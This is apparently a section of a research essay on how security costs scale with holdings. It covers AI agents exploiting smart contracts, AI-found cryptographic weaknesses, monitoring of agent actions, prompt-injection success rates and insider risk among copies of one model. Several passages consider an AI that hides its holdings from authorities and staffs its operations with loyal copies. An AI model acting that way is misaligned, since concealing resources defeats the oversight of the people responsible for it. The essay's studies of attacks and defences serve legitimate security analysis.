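When both sides have found only a few flaws, they have probably found different ones, so more searching by both gives the attacker more to work with. Once each side has found more than half the flaws, the defender has already fixed most of what the attacker finds. The attacker's effort must also rise steeply as the defender gets close to fixing everything. If there are 100 flaws, the attacker must find two to expect one usable flaw when the defender has fixed 50, ten when the defender has fixed 90, and all 100 when the defender has fixed 99.

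But the defender's advantage may come late, because a single flaw can be enough to empty an account. If 90 of the 100 flaws are fixed, an attacker as diligent as the defender will still find, on average, nine of the remaining ten.

Garfinkel and Dafoe measured investment, not wealth, but their model also applies to a holder whose wealth is growing. If larger holdings lead both sides to search the same software harder, a medium-sized holder could be more exposed than either a small or a very large one. The defender's spending also stops growing once the defender has found every flaw. If holdings grow by adding new software instead, the number of flaws grows too. Doubling N, A and D together doubles the number of usable flaws, so the holder gets no closer to finding them all.

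The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. Real software changes constantly, and defenders gain an advantage only if they find flaws faster than developers introduce them. The model also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar AI tools, they are more likely to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore considered the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous, but expected it to favour defence in the long run if the tools could find most flaws.

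They identified four conditions that together produce this pattern. Full coverage of any one weak point must stop attacks there, and the defender must be able to afford full coverage everywhere. Until the defender has full coverage, the attacker must be able to find gaps. Finally, success at any one point must do real damage, while failure at every point must leave the attacker with almost nothing.

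Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of hitting. If 10 missiles arrive, five get through on average. If both sides fire ten times as many, 50 get through. The ship can't fire enough interceptors to block every path, because they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing and other attacks that rely on deception for future work. A defender probably could never list every message that might fool a person or an AI agent, so those attacks may also keep favouring the attacker.

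### The smallest holding worth attacking

An attack has to bring in more than it costs, so holdings below a certain size are safe from anyone motivated only by profit. The best recent evidence on that size comes from smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and move money automatically. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) notes that thefts from smart contracts are often instant and irreversible, so the contracts' owners rely heavily on prevention.

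In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic and the MATS research programme, had AI agents search 2,849 recent contracts for flaws. Each contract's token had at least $1,000 available for trading, and all the attacks were simulated. One agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5, cost $3,476 in total, or $1.22 per contract. It found two unreported flaws, which yielded an average of $1,847 each at an average cost of $1,738, for an average profit of $109.

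On those figures, the break-even point is about $1,700 for an attacker who searches contracts more or less indiscriminately. Because the estimate rests on only two successes, the true figure could be several times higher or lower. Xiao and colleagues considered their costs a rough upper bound, because an attacker could skip contracts that were unlikely to have a usable flaw.

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, reached a similar order of magnitude with a model. They assumed that a search costs $3, that one contract in 1,000 has a usable flaw, and that an attacker and a defender are equally likely to find it first. An attacker then makes a profit on average if

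(1/1,000) × V / 2 > $3

which means that V must exceed $6,000. The defenders in the model are outside researchers who receive a reward worth 10 percent of the money at risk, so they break even only at $60,000. Gervais and Zhou concluded that widespread use of such tools could favour attackers. An owner is in a better position than these researchers, because it keeps the full value of any loss it prevents. If it searches its own code before release, it also has no race to win. Under the same assumptions, and if an attacker would otherwise be certain to find the flaw, the search is worth $3 to any owner with more than $3,000 at stake.

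Attackers spend most of their money searching contracts that turn out to be useless to them. *CyberChainBench* (2026) tests AI models on contracts with known flaws, and each attempted attack cost between $0.37 and $14.92. The cheapest model, DeepSeek V4, scored 36.6 percent, and the most expensive, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 20.2 percent. A thief who already knows that a contract has a flaw may therefore find even a few dollars worth taking.

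The break-even point has probably fallen since 2025. Xiao and colleagues estimated that an attacker could carry out 3.4 times as many successful attacks on the same computing budget as six months earlier. If the cost of unsuccessful searches fell as quickly, the break-even point would drop from about $1,700 to about $500. Higher success rates lower it further, because fewer searches miss an existing flaw. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 percent on a test of attacks on smart contracts, compared with 33.3 percent for GPT-5 about six months earlier. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could take $35 million in simulation from a set of recently attacked contracts. Neither gives a cost per attack, so they don't establish the exact break-even point now.

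Cheap attacks mainly remove the safety that small holders used to have. When a search costs about a dollar, an attacker can afford to search every contract above the break-even point, so a contract holding $10,000 is as certain to be searched as one holding $10 million. To that extent the threat has become independent of size, as it is in the Gordon-Loeb model. But a larger prize also justifies many more searches. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that a $10 million contract has a flaw, the expected prize is $10,000, enough to pay for about 8,000 attempts at $1.22 each.

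OpenAI notes that heavily used contracts get more scrutiny than those in its test and may be harder to attack. In Gervais and Zhou's model, cutting the share of flawed contracts from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 raises the attacker's break-even point from $6,000 to $600,000. To stay unprofitable to attack, an owner therefore has to make a flaw ten times less likely each time its holdings grow tenfold.

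The cost of keeping the expected loss constant as holdings grow depends on the kind of protection. Under the first Gordon-Loeb formula, with b equal to 1, making a breach ten times less likely eventually requires about ten times the spending, so spending has to grow in proportion to holdings. Under their second formula, where each additional $1,000 halves the chance of a breach, the same improvement costs about $3,300 more, whether the owner holds $1 million or $1 billion.

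## Which protections get cheaper per unit as holdings grow?

Some protections cost almost the same however much they guard. Encryption is the clearest example, because making a key slightly longer makes an attacker's search for it enormously longer. Expert designs, central monitoring and pooled reserves also cost less per dollar held as holdings grow, but only up to a point.

### Costs that an owner pays once

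An owner has to choose security software, write rules for approving payments and hire experts to design the system, however much it holds. Suppose this work costs $500,000 a year at any level of holdings, and all other protection costs 0.2 cents a year for each dollar held. Security then costs 5.2 cents per dollar on holdings of $10 million, 0.7 cents on $100 million and 0.25 cents on $1 billion.

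The saving runs out as the fixed part becomes a smaller share of the total. With a fixed cost F, a further cost c per dollar and holdings H, the cost elasticity is

cH / (F + cH)

In the example, it is 0.04 at $10 million, 0.5 at $250 million and 0.98 at $10 billion. Above $10 billion, growth brings almost no further saving.

A cost also stays fixed only while new holdings fit the existing design. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Many systems depend on the same certificates and signatures, so updating those reaches all of the systems at once, according to NSA advice reported in iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. But where each device or application comes with its own cryptography, an organisation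 has to make many separate updates, a problem the company QuSecure raised in MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Some equipment may need replacing. An AI can therefore reuse one design as it adds identical servers, but has to pay for a new design each time it acquires a different kind of asset.

### Keys and hard problems

Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without a key, which is a secret number. If the method has no flaw, an attacker can only guess the key, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If a key is just long enough to make an attack on $1,000 unprofitable, protecting $1 billion takes about 20 more bits, because doubling 20 times multiplies the attacker's work by about a million.

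Real keys have so much margin that the owner doesn't need even those 20 bits. The most widely used version of AES, a standard encryption method, has a 128-bit key with about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. If a dollar paid for a million billion guesses, trying half of the values would cost more than a billion times the world's yearly output. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda says in Ars Technica's *Contrary to popular superstition, AES 128 is just fine* (2026) that quantum computers do not change this. The cost elasticity of encryption is therefore close to zero, compared with 1 when the defender has to match the attacker's spending.

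In *Creating a Cooperative Future*, Omohundro (2009) applies this kind of advantage to conflicts between AI systems that can redesign themselves. He argues that each system will try to become so complex that its rivals waste resources on understanding it and competing with it, which he calls "Mutually Assured Distraction". This drains every side, so they all have a reason to prefer peace. Because posing a hard problem takes less effort than solving it, some weaker parties could survive alongside stronger ones.

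The argument assumes that P differs from NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Finding a decryption key belongs to NP, because anyone can test a proposed key by trying it. If P equalled NP, a rival could in principle solve such a problem about as easily as the owner could pose it. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in early December 2026.

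Even if P differs from NP, secure encryption may not exist, because problems can be hard in their worst cases yet easy in the typical cases that a cipher would use. Encryption needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nobody has proved that any function now in use is one, according to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022). A proof that P equals NP might still leave working ciphers intact, because the method of solution might be too slow to use. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Axios, in *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), that such a proof would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice.

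In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in which a computer must find settings for n yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions. The hypothesis held that the time needed grows exponentially with n. OpenAI's algorithm takes time that grows roughly as

exp(n / √log n)

according to Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*. This is slower than exponential growth, but only slightly. Doubling n from one million to two million multiplies the exponent by about 1.95, where the hypothesis implied 2.

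Working ciphers are safe from this algorithm. An attacker could write the search for a 128-bit AES key as a 3-SAT problem, but that would take thousands of variables. With 5,000 variables, and ignoring constants, the formula gives about 2^2,470 steps, far more than the 2^128 needed to try every key. Russell Impagliazzo, who co-proposed the hypothesis, said in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he expects no immediate consequences for almost everyone. The refutation does weaken the case for trusting that a problem is hard merely because experts have failed to solve it for decades, and Omohundro's argument depends on that kind of trust.

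Attacks on particular ciphers matter more to an owner. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model had found weaknesses in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that nobody had deployed, and in a shortened version of AES. The HAWK attack roughly halved the scheme's bits of security. Doubling the key size could in theory repair the scheme with some loss of efficiency, according to Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). The AES attack was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, equivalent to removing fewer than ten bits from a key. It also needs so much data that transmitting it at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years, according to *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026).

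The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that each discovery cost about $100,000 in computing. If such a discovery did break a cipher in use, an attacker could spread that cost across attacks on everyone who relied on the cipher. A small holder therefore can't assume that its holdings are too small to justify the research.

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had helped them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said that the US government's post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses. Even so, both companies moved up their plans to replace their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. The cost of replacing encryption depends mainly on how many different systems an owner has, and very little on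 how much money they hold.

A cryptocurrency owner has less control over when to switch to quantum-resistant signatures, because a wallet must use a signature method the network accepts, and no single holder can change that method for the whole network. Bitcoin and Ethereum both rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break it.

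Encryption reduces guarding a fortune to guarding one short secret key, and the cost of the encryption itself does not rise with the amount protected. But a key that controls $1 billion is worth $1 billion to a thief, so the cost of keeping it safe may still have to rise with the holdings. Most thieves attack the software around the encryption rather than the mathematics, an expert told Infosecurity Magazine in *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*. They can also bribe an insider or trick the agent that holds the key.

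### One team watching everything

A team that monitors all of an owner's assets can notice attacks that separate teams would miss. Suppose an owner has 100 accounts that each average one failed login a day, and an attacker tries one password on each of 50 of them. Someone looking at a single account sees at most one extra failure, which is not unusual. The central team sees about 150 failures instead of 100, when the daily total normally varies by only about 10.

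This advantage grows with the number of accounts. If an attacker tries half of them, the extra failures grow in proportion to that number, while the normal variation in failures grows only with the square root of that number. But the total number of failures doesn't help detect an attacker who makes one attempt on one carefully chosen account.

A four-year study of 504 American higher-education institutions, by Che-Wei Liu, Peng Huang and Henry Lucas, also supports central control. Institutions that made their IT decisions centrally had fewer breaches, and those with a wide mix of systems and suppliers appeared to benefit more, according to the University of Maryland's business school (Maryland Smith, 2020). The study compared institutions by who made IT decisions, so monitoring may account for only part of the difference. Universities that centralise may also be better run in other ways.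 The association does not show that large universities are safer than small ones.

False alarms limit how much work one team can take on. Suppose an owner's AI agents perform one million actions a day, of which 10 are hostile. The monitoring software catches 99 percent of hostile actions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. It raises about 1,010 alarms a day, of which about 1,000 are false, so each alarm has about a 1 percent chance of being a real attack. If people spend 10 minutes on each alarm, checking one day's alarms takes about 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts.

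With ten times as many actions, the software raises 10,000 false alarms and the owner needs about 210 shifts a day. If there are still 10 hostile actions, only one alarm in 1,000 is real. The owner could keep the work at 21 shifts a day by making the software ten times less likely to flag a harmless action, but it would then usually miss more attacks too.

The work of checking alarms grows with the number of actions an agent takes, not with their value. An agent that makes the same number of payments, each ten times larger, raises no more alarms. AI reviewers could also make each check much cheaper. At 10 cents per alarm, checking 10,000 alarms a day costs about $1,000. That bill would still grow in proportion to activity, but a large holder might hardly notice it.

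### Reserves for the worst week

An owner with many sites doesn't need a full emergency team at each one. Suppose each site has a 1 percent chance each week of an attack that occupies one team all week, and that attacks on different sites are independent. The table shows how many teams the owner needs to cover every emergency in at least 99.5 percent of weeks.

| Number of sites | Teams needed | Sites per team |
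|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 4 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 53 |
| 10,000 | About 126 | About 80 |

Pooling reduces the number of teams needed per site most when the owner is small. The first tenfold increase in sites requires no extra teams, while the last requires between six and seven times as many. An owner of any size needs at least one team per 100 sites, because emergencies average one per 100 sites.

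The same arithmetic applies to money set aside for losses. If an owner divides $100 million equally into 100 separate compartments, each with a 1 percent chance of being emptied in a year, a $4 million reserve covers the losses in at least 99.5 percent of years. For the same coverage, a single store with a 1 percent chance of being emptied needs a reserve of the full $100 million. The average loss is $1 million a year in both cases, so pooling the compartments' risks reduces the reserve needed but not the average loss.

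Insurance offers the same benefit to small owners, because an insurer can pool the risks of thousands of customers. The premium has to cover the average loss plus the insurer's costs, so it rises roughly in proportion to the amount insured if the risk per dollar stays the same. Insurance therefore narrows the gap between large and small holders, if those holders have a legal owner who can buy it.

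Pooling fails when emergencies coincide. If one week in 100 brings an attack on all 100 sites at once, for example through a shared flaw, an owner with four teams leaves 96 sites without help. Covering 99.5 percent of weeks would then take 100 teams, the same number as if each site had its own. Insurers have the same problem, which gives them reason to exclude losses that could hit all their customers at once, or to charge more for covering them.

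### Defences that many owners share

Owners can also save by using protection that someone else has built. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, reported in December 2026 that 73 percent of the human traffic reaching its network already had post-quantum encryption, according to Coin Insider. Its customers did not have to design that encryption. The figure measures how widely the encryption is used, not how many thefts it has prevented.

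Some evidence suggests that buying in expertise reduces breaches. *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing*, an earlier version of the university study by Liu, Huang and Lucas, found that among 505 institutions, those that outsourced their information security were less likely to suffer a breach. They corrected for possible differences between universities that chose to outsource and the rest, although no such correction can rule out every other explanation.

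Sharing information about threats can spread the cost of expert analysis in the same way. In November 2026 Anthropic gave outside cryptographers and the US government draft papers on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, then published its assessment that the new attack fell far short of breaking either standard. According to a statement quoted in Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the panel advised organisations to combine schemes based on different mathematics and to make each scheme easy to replace. Holders of any size could read this advice for free.

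Some warnings are too dangerous to share in full. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding their methods for finding the weaknesses they disclosed in December, because attackers could use those methods too. Threat exchanges also depend on members sharing what they know, and each member can gain by leaving others to contribute.

Shared defences make security cheaper without necessarily favouring large holders. A cloud provider can pass on the savings from its scale to a customer with $10,000 as well as to one with $1 billion. Customers still have to decide which of their agents may spend money and check what those agents do. A large holder with many agents has more of this work, and the provider can do little to reduce it.

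## Which security problems get worse as holdings grow?

As holdings grow, the owner usually adds accounts, machines, software and suppliers. Each addition gives attackers another place to start, and an attack on one part can spread to others connected to it. Each dollar may therefore be at greater risk than when the owner held less, even if the owner protects every part as well as before.

### More parts and more connections

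An agent's attack surface grows with the number of parts it has to secure, not with their value. If its single wallet grows from $1 million to $10 million, the attack surface stays the same, but if it opens nine more wallets, it has ten keys to protect instead of one.

The number of links in a system can grow faster than the number of parts. If every part connects directly to every other, n parts have n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 45 links for 10 parts, 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000. If an owner had to check every link, the work would grow almost with the square of the number of parts.

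Real systems have far fewer links than they could, because each link takes work to set up and most parts have no reason to communicate. *Computing Optimal Security Strategies for Interdependent Assets* (Letchford and Vorobeychik, 2012) uses a map of the internet with 6,474 networks and 13,233 links, out of about 21 million possible. Each network had about four links on average. If a system keeps that average as it grows, the number of links grows only in proportion to the number of parts.

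An attack can spread widely through an agent's holdings even when each part has only a few links to others. Letchford and Vorobeychik simulated attacks that could spread among 100 linked targets. The owner's expected loss jumped once targets averaged more than one link each, because many of them then formed one large connected group. As links increased, spending on defence rose at first, then fell, because protecting every target cost too much and protecting only some achieved little. So a large holder that spends little on security per dollar held may have given up on protection it can't afford, rather than benefited from an economy of scale.

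One remedy is to divide the holdings into compartments. Two Federal Reserve economists, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, calculated the effect for a large fleet of AI agents that can compromise one another. Let β be the number of others that each compromised agent would compromise on average. If β is below 1, outbreaks die out after reaching a few agents. If β is above 1, an outbreak that takes hold reaches a share S of the fleet, where

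S = 1 − e^(−βS)

When β is 2, S is about 80 percent. Splitting the fleet into ten isolated groups limits an outbreak that starts in one group to 8 percent of the fleet. But an attacker who starts in all ten groups at once still reaches 80 percent, and automation makes simultaneous attacks cheaper.

Compartments also cost money to run, because they can't share resources. Imagine 100 accounts whose daily payments each vary independently by about $10,000. To avoid running out, the owner keeps three times that amount in each account, or $3 million in all. If all the payments came from one account, they would vary by only about $100,000, and $300,000 would be enough. If idle cash could otherwise earn 5 percent, separating the accounts costs $135,000 a year. The owner must also pay to protect 100 keys, and both costs grow roughly in proportion to the number of compartments.

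### When any one part can let an attacker in

Compartments matter most where a breach anywhere exposes everything. If each part has an independent chance p of a breach in a year, the chance that at least one of n parts fails is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Number of parts | Chance of at least one breach if each part has a 1 percent risk | Risk per part that keeps the total at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 percent | 10 percent |
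| 10 | 9.6 percent | 1.05 percent |
| 100 | 63 percent | 0.105 percent |
| 1,000 | More than 99.99 percent | 0.0105 percent |

An owner with 1,000 parts has to make each one about 100 times safer than an owner with ten parts does to face the same overall risk. The security specialist Dan Geer did a similar calculation in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* for companies in which one infected computer would infect all the others. A company with 5,000 computers has an even chance of losing them all if each has a one in 7,200 risk of infection. A company with 100,000 computers has the same chance if each has a risk of only one in 144,000.

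Expected losses can therefore grow much faster than holdings. Suppose each part holds $1 million and has a 0.01 percent yearly chance of a breach, and a breach of any part exposes all the others. With 100 parts, the expected loss is about $1 million a year. With 1,000 parts, it is about $95 million, because the amount at stake is ten times larger and the chance of losing it is almost ten times higher. For the same reason, the best level of spending in the earlier example of 100 exposed components grew as holdings to the power of 1.5.

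The owner can reverse this effect by requiring several parts to fail before an attack succeeds. If every payment needs approval from two agents, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of approving a fraudulent payment, the chance that both approve it is one in 10,000. However, the second check adds work to every payment, and payments stop whenever either agent is unavailable.

The benefit depends heavily on the two agents failing independently. If half of each agent's failures come from a flaw they share, the chance that both approve the fraud is about one in 200, which is 50 times higher than if their failures were independent.

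### Why people who share a defence underpay for it

Owners often rely on defences they share with others, such as common software or a joint monitoring service. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian builds on a 1983 analysis by Jack Hirshleifer and compares such defences to a city wall. Sometimes each builder makes the whole wall stronger, so safety depends on everyone's total effort. In a weakest-link case, attackers get in at the lowest point, so only the smallest effort counts. In a best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

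When safety depends on total effort, each owner has a reason to let the others pay, which economists call free riding. Suppose 100 owners each have $1 million at stake and share one defence that follows the first Gordon-Loeb formula, with the same numbers as before. An owner deciding alone would stop paying once the total reached about $31,000, because another dollar would save that owner less than a dollar, even though it would save the group almost $100. The best total for the group is about $315,000. If the owners pay only a tenth of that, their combined expected losses are about $3.2 million a year, ten times what they would be at the best total.

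As more owners share a defence in Varian's model, the total they separately choose to spend stays the same while the best total for the group rises, so the gap widens. Best-shot defences, where the largest single effort protects everyone, have the same problem because the owner making that effort considers only its own losses.

Weakest-link defences are less prone to free riding, because an owner that cuts back lowers everyone's protection, including its own. Owners with the same costs and stakes can reach the best level of protection without outside pressure, but they can also get stuck at a lower level, since no owner gains by raising its protection alone. If costs differ, the owner that finds protection most expensive sets the level for everyone. A larger group is more likely to include an owner with very high costs, so reliability tends to fall as the group grows.

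Courts can correct some of this. Varian shows that when security depends on total effort, a court can fix the problem by charging the losses to whoever could have prevented them at the lowest cost. When security depends on the weakest link, the court has to set a standard of care and penalise anyone who falls below it. Both remedies work only if a court can identify and charge the owners, so they don't help an AI that is hiding its holdings.

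A single owner of all 100 parts has no reason to free ride, because it bears every loss. This is an advantage of size, but an owner can lose it by dividing the work among many agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one AI agent or a team of nine to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software. Agents in teams often kept to their own tasks and left the safety of the whole system to others. The gap varied widely between models and tasks, and the study tested medical safety, not defence against attackers. Putting one agent in charge of safety and giving the whole team a written safety specification closed the gap.

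### Mergers and mismatched systems

A system also becomes harder to protect when its parts work in different ways. In 1999, the security expert Bruce Schneier called complexity the worst enemy of security, and *Complexity Is the Worst Enemy of Security* (2025) applies that principle to whole organisations. Complex systems give attackers more openings and are harder for defenders to understand.

Some of the best evidence comes from a study by Hüseyin Tanriverdi, Juhee Kwon and Ghiyoung Im of data breaches at 445 groups of American hospitals between 2009 and 2017, described in Texas McCombs' *‘Good Complexity’ Can Make Hospital Networks More Cybersecure*. The researchers distinguished complicated groups, in which many parts share information in structured ways, from complex ones, in which the sharing is unstructured. The most complex groups, measured by the variety of referrals between their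 hospitals, were 29 percent more likely than average to suffer a breach. Groups that offered many types of medical service, or left strategic decisions to individual hospitals, were also more vulnerable.

Many of these groups had grown by merging, often without standardising their technology afterwards. Clement (2023), in *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals*, compared American hospitals before and after mergers between 2010 and 2022. Breaches more than doubled in the two years after a merger, among both the buyers and the hospitals they bought. This suggests that security depends on how an owner grows as well as on its final size. An AI that takes over other people's systems also takes on the differences between those systems.

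As a remedy, Tanriverdi and colleagues examined a common data platform, such as a central data warehouse. It converts different kinds of records into one format, controls how they move and applies the same security settings everywhere. They estimated that it would reduce breaches by up to 47 percent in the most complicated groups. Since hospitals did not adopt these platforms at random, better management may explain part of the difference.

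A platform adds another layer of technology, so complexity may rise before it falls. The platform also puts more data in one place and makes more of the organisation depend on the same software. As Geer observed, an owner can make all its computers alike and manage their risks consistently, or make them different so that some survive an attack.

### One flaw in many copies

Backups protect against random faults but not against a flaw that every copy has. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues made this argument in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) about Microsoft Windows, which then accounted for 94 percent of consumer operating software sold in the United States. Worms, programs that copy themselves between computers, spread rapidly because nearly all their targets had the same weaknesses. More computers of the same kind would only have given the worms more targets.

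A shared flaw can cause damage without an attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The software was meant to protect those computers, and many organisations had installed it on most of their machines.

AI agents may be even more alike, because thousands of them can run the same model. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three companies supply the models for more than 80 percent of deployments. Copies of one model are also poor at checking one another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a model that tends to write a certain flaw into software will probably miss the same flaw when it reviews or tests the software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that when agents pass work to one another,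 an agent with the same blind spots may accept a mistaken result and build on it.

Nagaraj and Lee show that adding agents does not reduce this kind of risk. Suppose each agent holds the same amount and has a 1 percent chance of losing it in a year. If the failures are independent, the average loss in the worst 5 percent of years is about 3.4 percent of holdings with 100 agents, 1.7 percent with 1,000 and 1.2 percent with 10,000. If a shared flaw causes every failure, the average loss in those years is 20 percent of holdings, however many agents there are. As with a single store, the long-run average loss is the same in both cases, but with a shared flaw the owner needs a much larger reserve and could lose everything at once.

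The average cost also rises if a larger fleet attracts more attackers. If finding a flaw costs $1 million and yields $10,000 from each agent that has it, the search is worthwhile only when more than 100 agents share the flaw. An owner with a private model could pass that number simply by adding agents. A popular public model, like a widely used cipher, probably already has enough other users to make the search worthwhile.

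### How much does variety help?

Using several different models may not eliminate shared flaws, because models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that separately developed systems may process information in similar ways and so share weaknesses.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested how much variety among models reduces the variance in their trading. Seven models each responded to 64 market scenarios. For each model, the researchers removed the part of its trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left. If the models had been independent, averaging enough of them would have cancelled out this remainder. Instead, averaging could cut its variance only by about half, from 0.021 for a single model to 0.010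 for an unlimited number.

The correlation was stronger between more capable models, but whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. With only 21 pairs of models, a modest effect of sharing a company could easily have gone undetected. Still, the experiment gives an owner little reason to assume that buying from two companies provides two independent defences.

Ross and colleagues also simulated markets in which every AI trader read the same false commentary about an asset's value. Pricing errors grew as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random, reaching five to seven times the baseline when every trader was an AI. When the information was accurate, adding AI traders made prices more accurate. A mix of models may therefore offer little protection if they all rely on the same source.

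The estimate of how much models have in common is higher for forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors always moved together. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

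Trading and forecasting do not test resistance to attack. The closest evidence comes from a public competition in prompt injection, which means planting text for an AI agent to read and obey as an instruction. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues found that between 0.5 and 8.5 percent of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Some strategies worked on models from several companies. Other attacks did not carry over, including 95 that worked on one of Alibaba's Qwen models but on none of the closed models tested. Using different models should therefore stop some attacks but not all.

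Using several different models works best when each can reach only part of the holdings. Suppose an owner uses four models, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a serious flaw in a given year. If every model can reach all the holdings, the chance of losing everything rises from 1 percent with a single model to 3.9 percent, because a flaw in any of the four could let an attacker in. The chance falls to one in 100 million if each model can reach only its own quarter, though the expected loss is still 1 percent of holdings a year. Shared flaws would make a total loss much more likely than one in 100 million, but still less likely than with a single model.

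Large owners can more easily afford to use several different designs, because each design is a fixed cost they can spread over their holdings. An owner doesn't need more designs just because it holds more money. But each design needs its own expertise and updates, which brings back some of the complexity that a common platform removes.

Large owners have a harder time finding insurance for the remaining risk. Trout and colleagues report that insurers limit their exposure to shared AI failures by excluding some of them, such as large outages at model suppliers, and capping policies at tens of millions of dollars. A $50 million cap could cover everything an owner with $20 million might lose, but only 5 percent of what an owner with $1 billion has at stake. The larger owner must hold reserves against the rest or accept the risk of losing it.

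## Do many copies of one AI have less insider risk and coordination cost than human staff?

A human employer has to trust insiders with different loyalties. An AI can instead staff its operations with copies of one model, which start with the same dispositions. Whether that makes insider security cheaper depends on how similar the copies stay and who or what they are loyal to.

### What insiders cost human employers

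The Ponemon Institute interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations for its *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026). Organisations with fewer than 500 employees spent an average of $8.9 million a year on insider incidents, and those with more than 75,000 spent $28.4 million. That is at least $17,800 per employee in the small organisations and less than $380 in the large ones. Headcount differs at least 150-fold between the two groups but cost only about threefold, so the elasticity of cost with respect to headcount is at most about 0.23.

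The true elasticity is probably higher, because the study covered only organisations that had at least one serious insider incident, which leaves out small organisations that had none. If nine in ten small organisations had no incident and no costs, the average for small organisations would be $890,000, and the elasticity could be as high as 0.69. The gap in costs between small and large organisations also varies between editions. An earlier edition, reported in Security Magazine, gave $1.8 million for the smallest organisations and $20 million for the largest, which puts the upper limit on the elasticity at 0.48.

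DTEX, which sells tools for managing insider risk, sponsored the study. In a blog post on the 2025 edition, DTEX cited a cost of $26.2 million at companies with 25,001 to 75,000 employees as a sign that security is hard to scale. But that total comes to less than $1,050 per employee, far below what the small organisations in the 2026 edition spent per head.

Disloyalty accounts for only about 24 percent of the cost. Of the average $19.5 million a year, careless employees cost these organisations $10.3 million, malicious insiders $4.7 million and outsiders using stolen credentials $4.5 million. Loyal AI agents can also make mistakes, and prompt injection can turn one against its owner, much as a stolen password lets an outsider pose as an employee.

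### The case for copies

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) makes the main argument that copies need less policing. It concerns emulations, which are hypothetical programs that reproduce the workings of a particular human brain. Like today's AI models, they could be saved, copied and deleted. Shulman argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

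Such a group could produce trustworthy members in three steps. It would save one emulation and put copies of it through exhaustive psychological tests and staged temptations, while inspecting their software directly. It would then fill every post with fresh copies of the version that passed. Finally, it would delete each copy after a short time, before experience could change its values. Shulman thought any number of copies could then work together without needing courts or contracts.

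Vetting copies of one AI has strong economies of scale because one test covers them all. If vetting a human employee costs $1,000, vetting 1,000 employees costs $1 million and vetting 10,000 costs $10 million. A $1 million test of one model covers either number of copies, although the owner has to repeat it for each new version.

In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that shared values guarantee much less than Shulman suggested. Agents that want the same thing can still coordinate badly, and finding and removing differences in values may be expensive. He added that property rights and contracts already achieve most of the gains Shulman described. An owner needs these anyway to deal with outsiders, so applying them to its own copies should cost little more. But an AI hiding its holdings from the authorities can't use the courts, so loyal copies would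 be worth more to it than to an authorised holder.

### One traitor in a thousand

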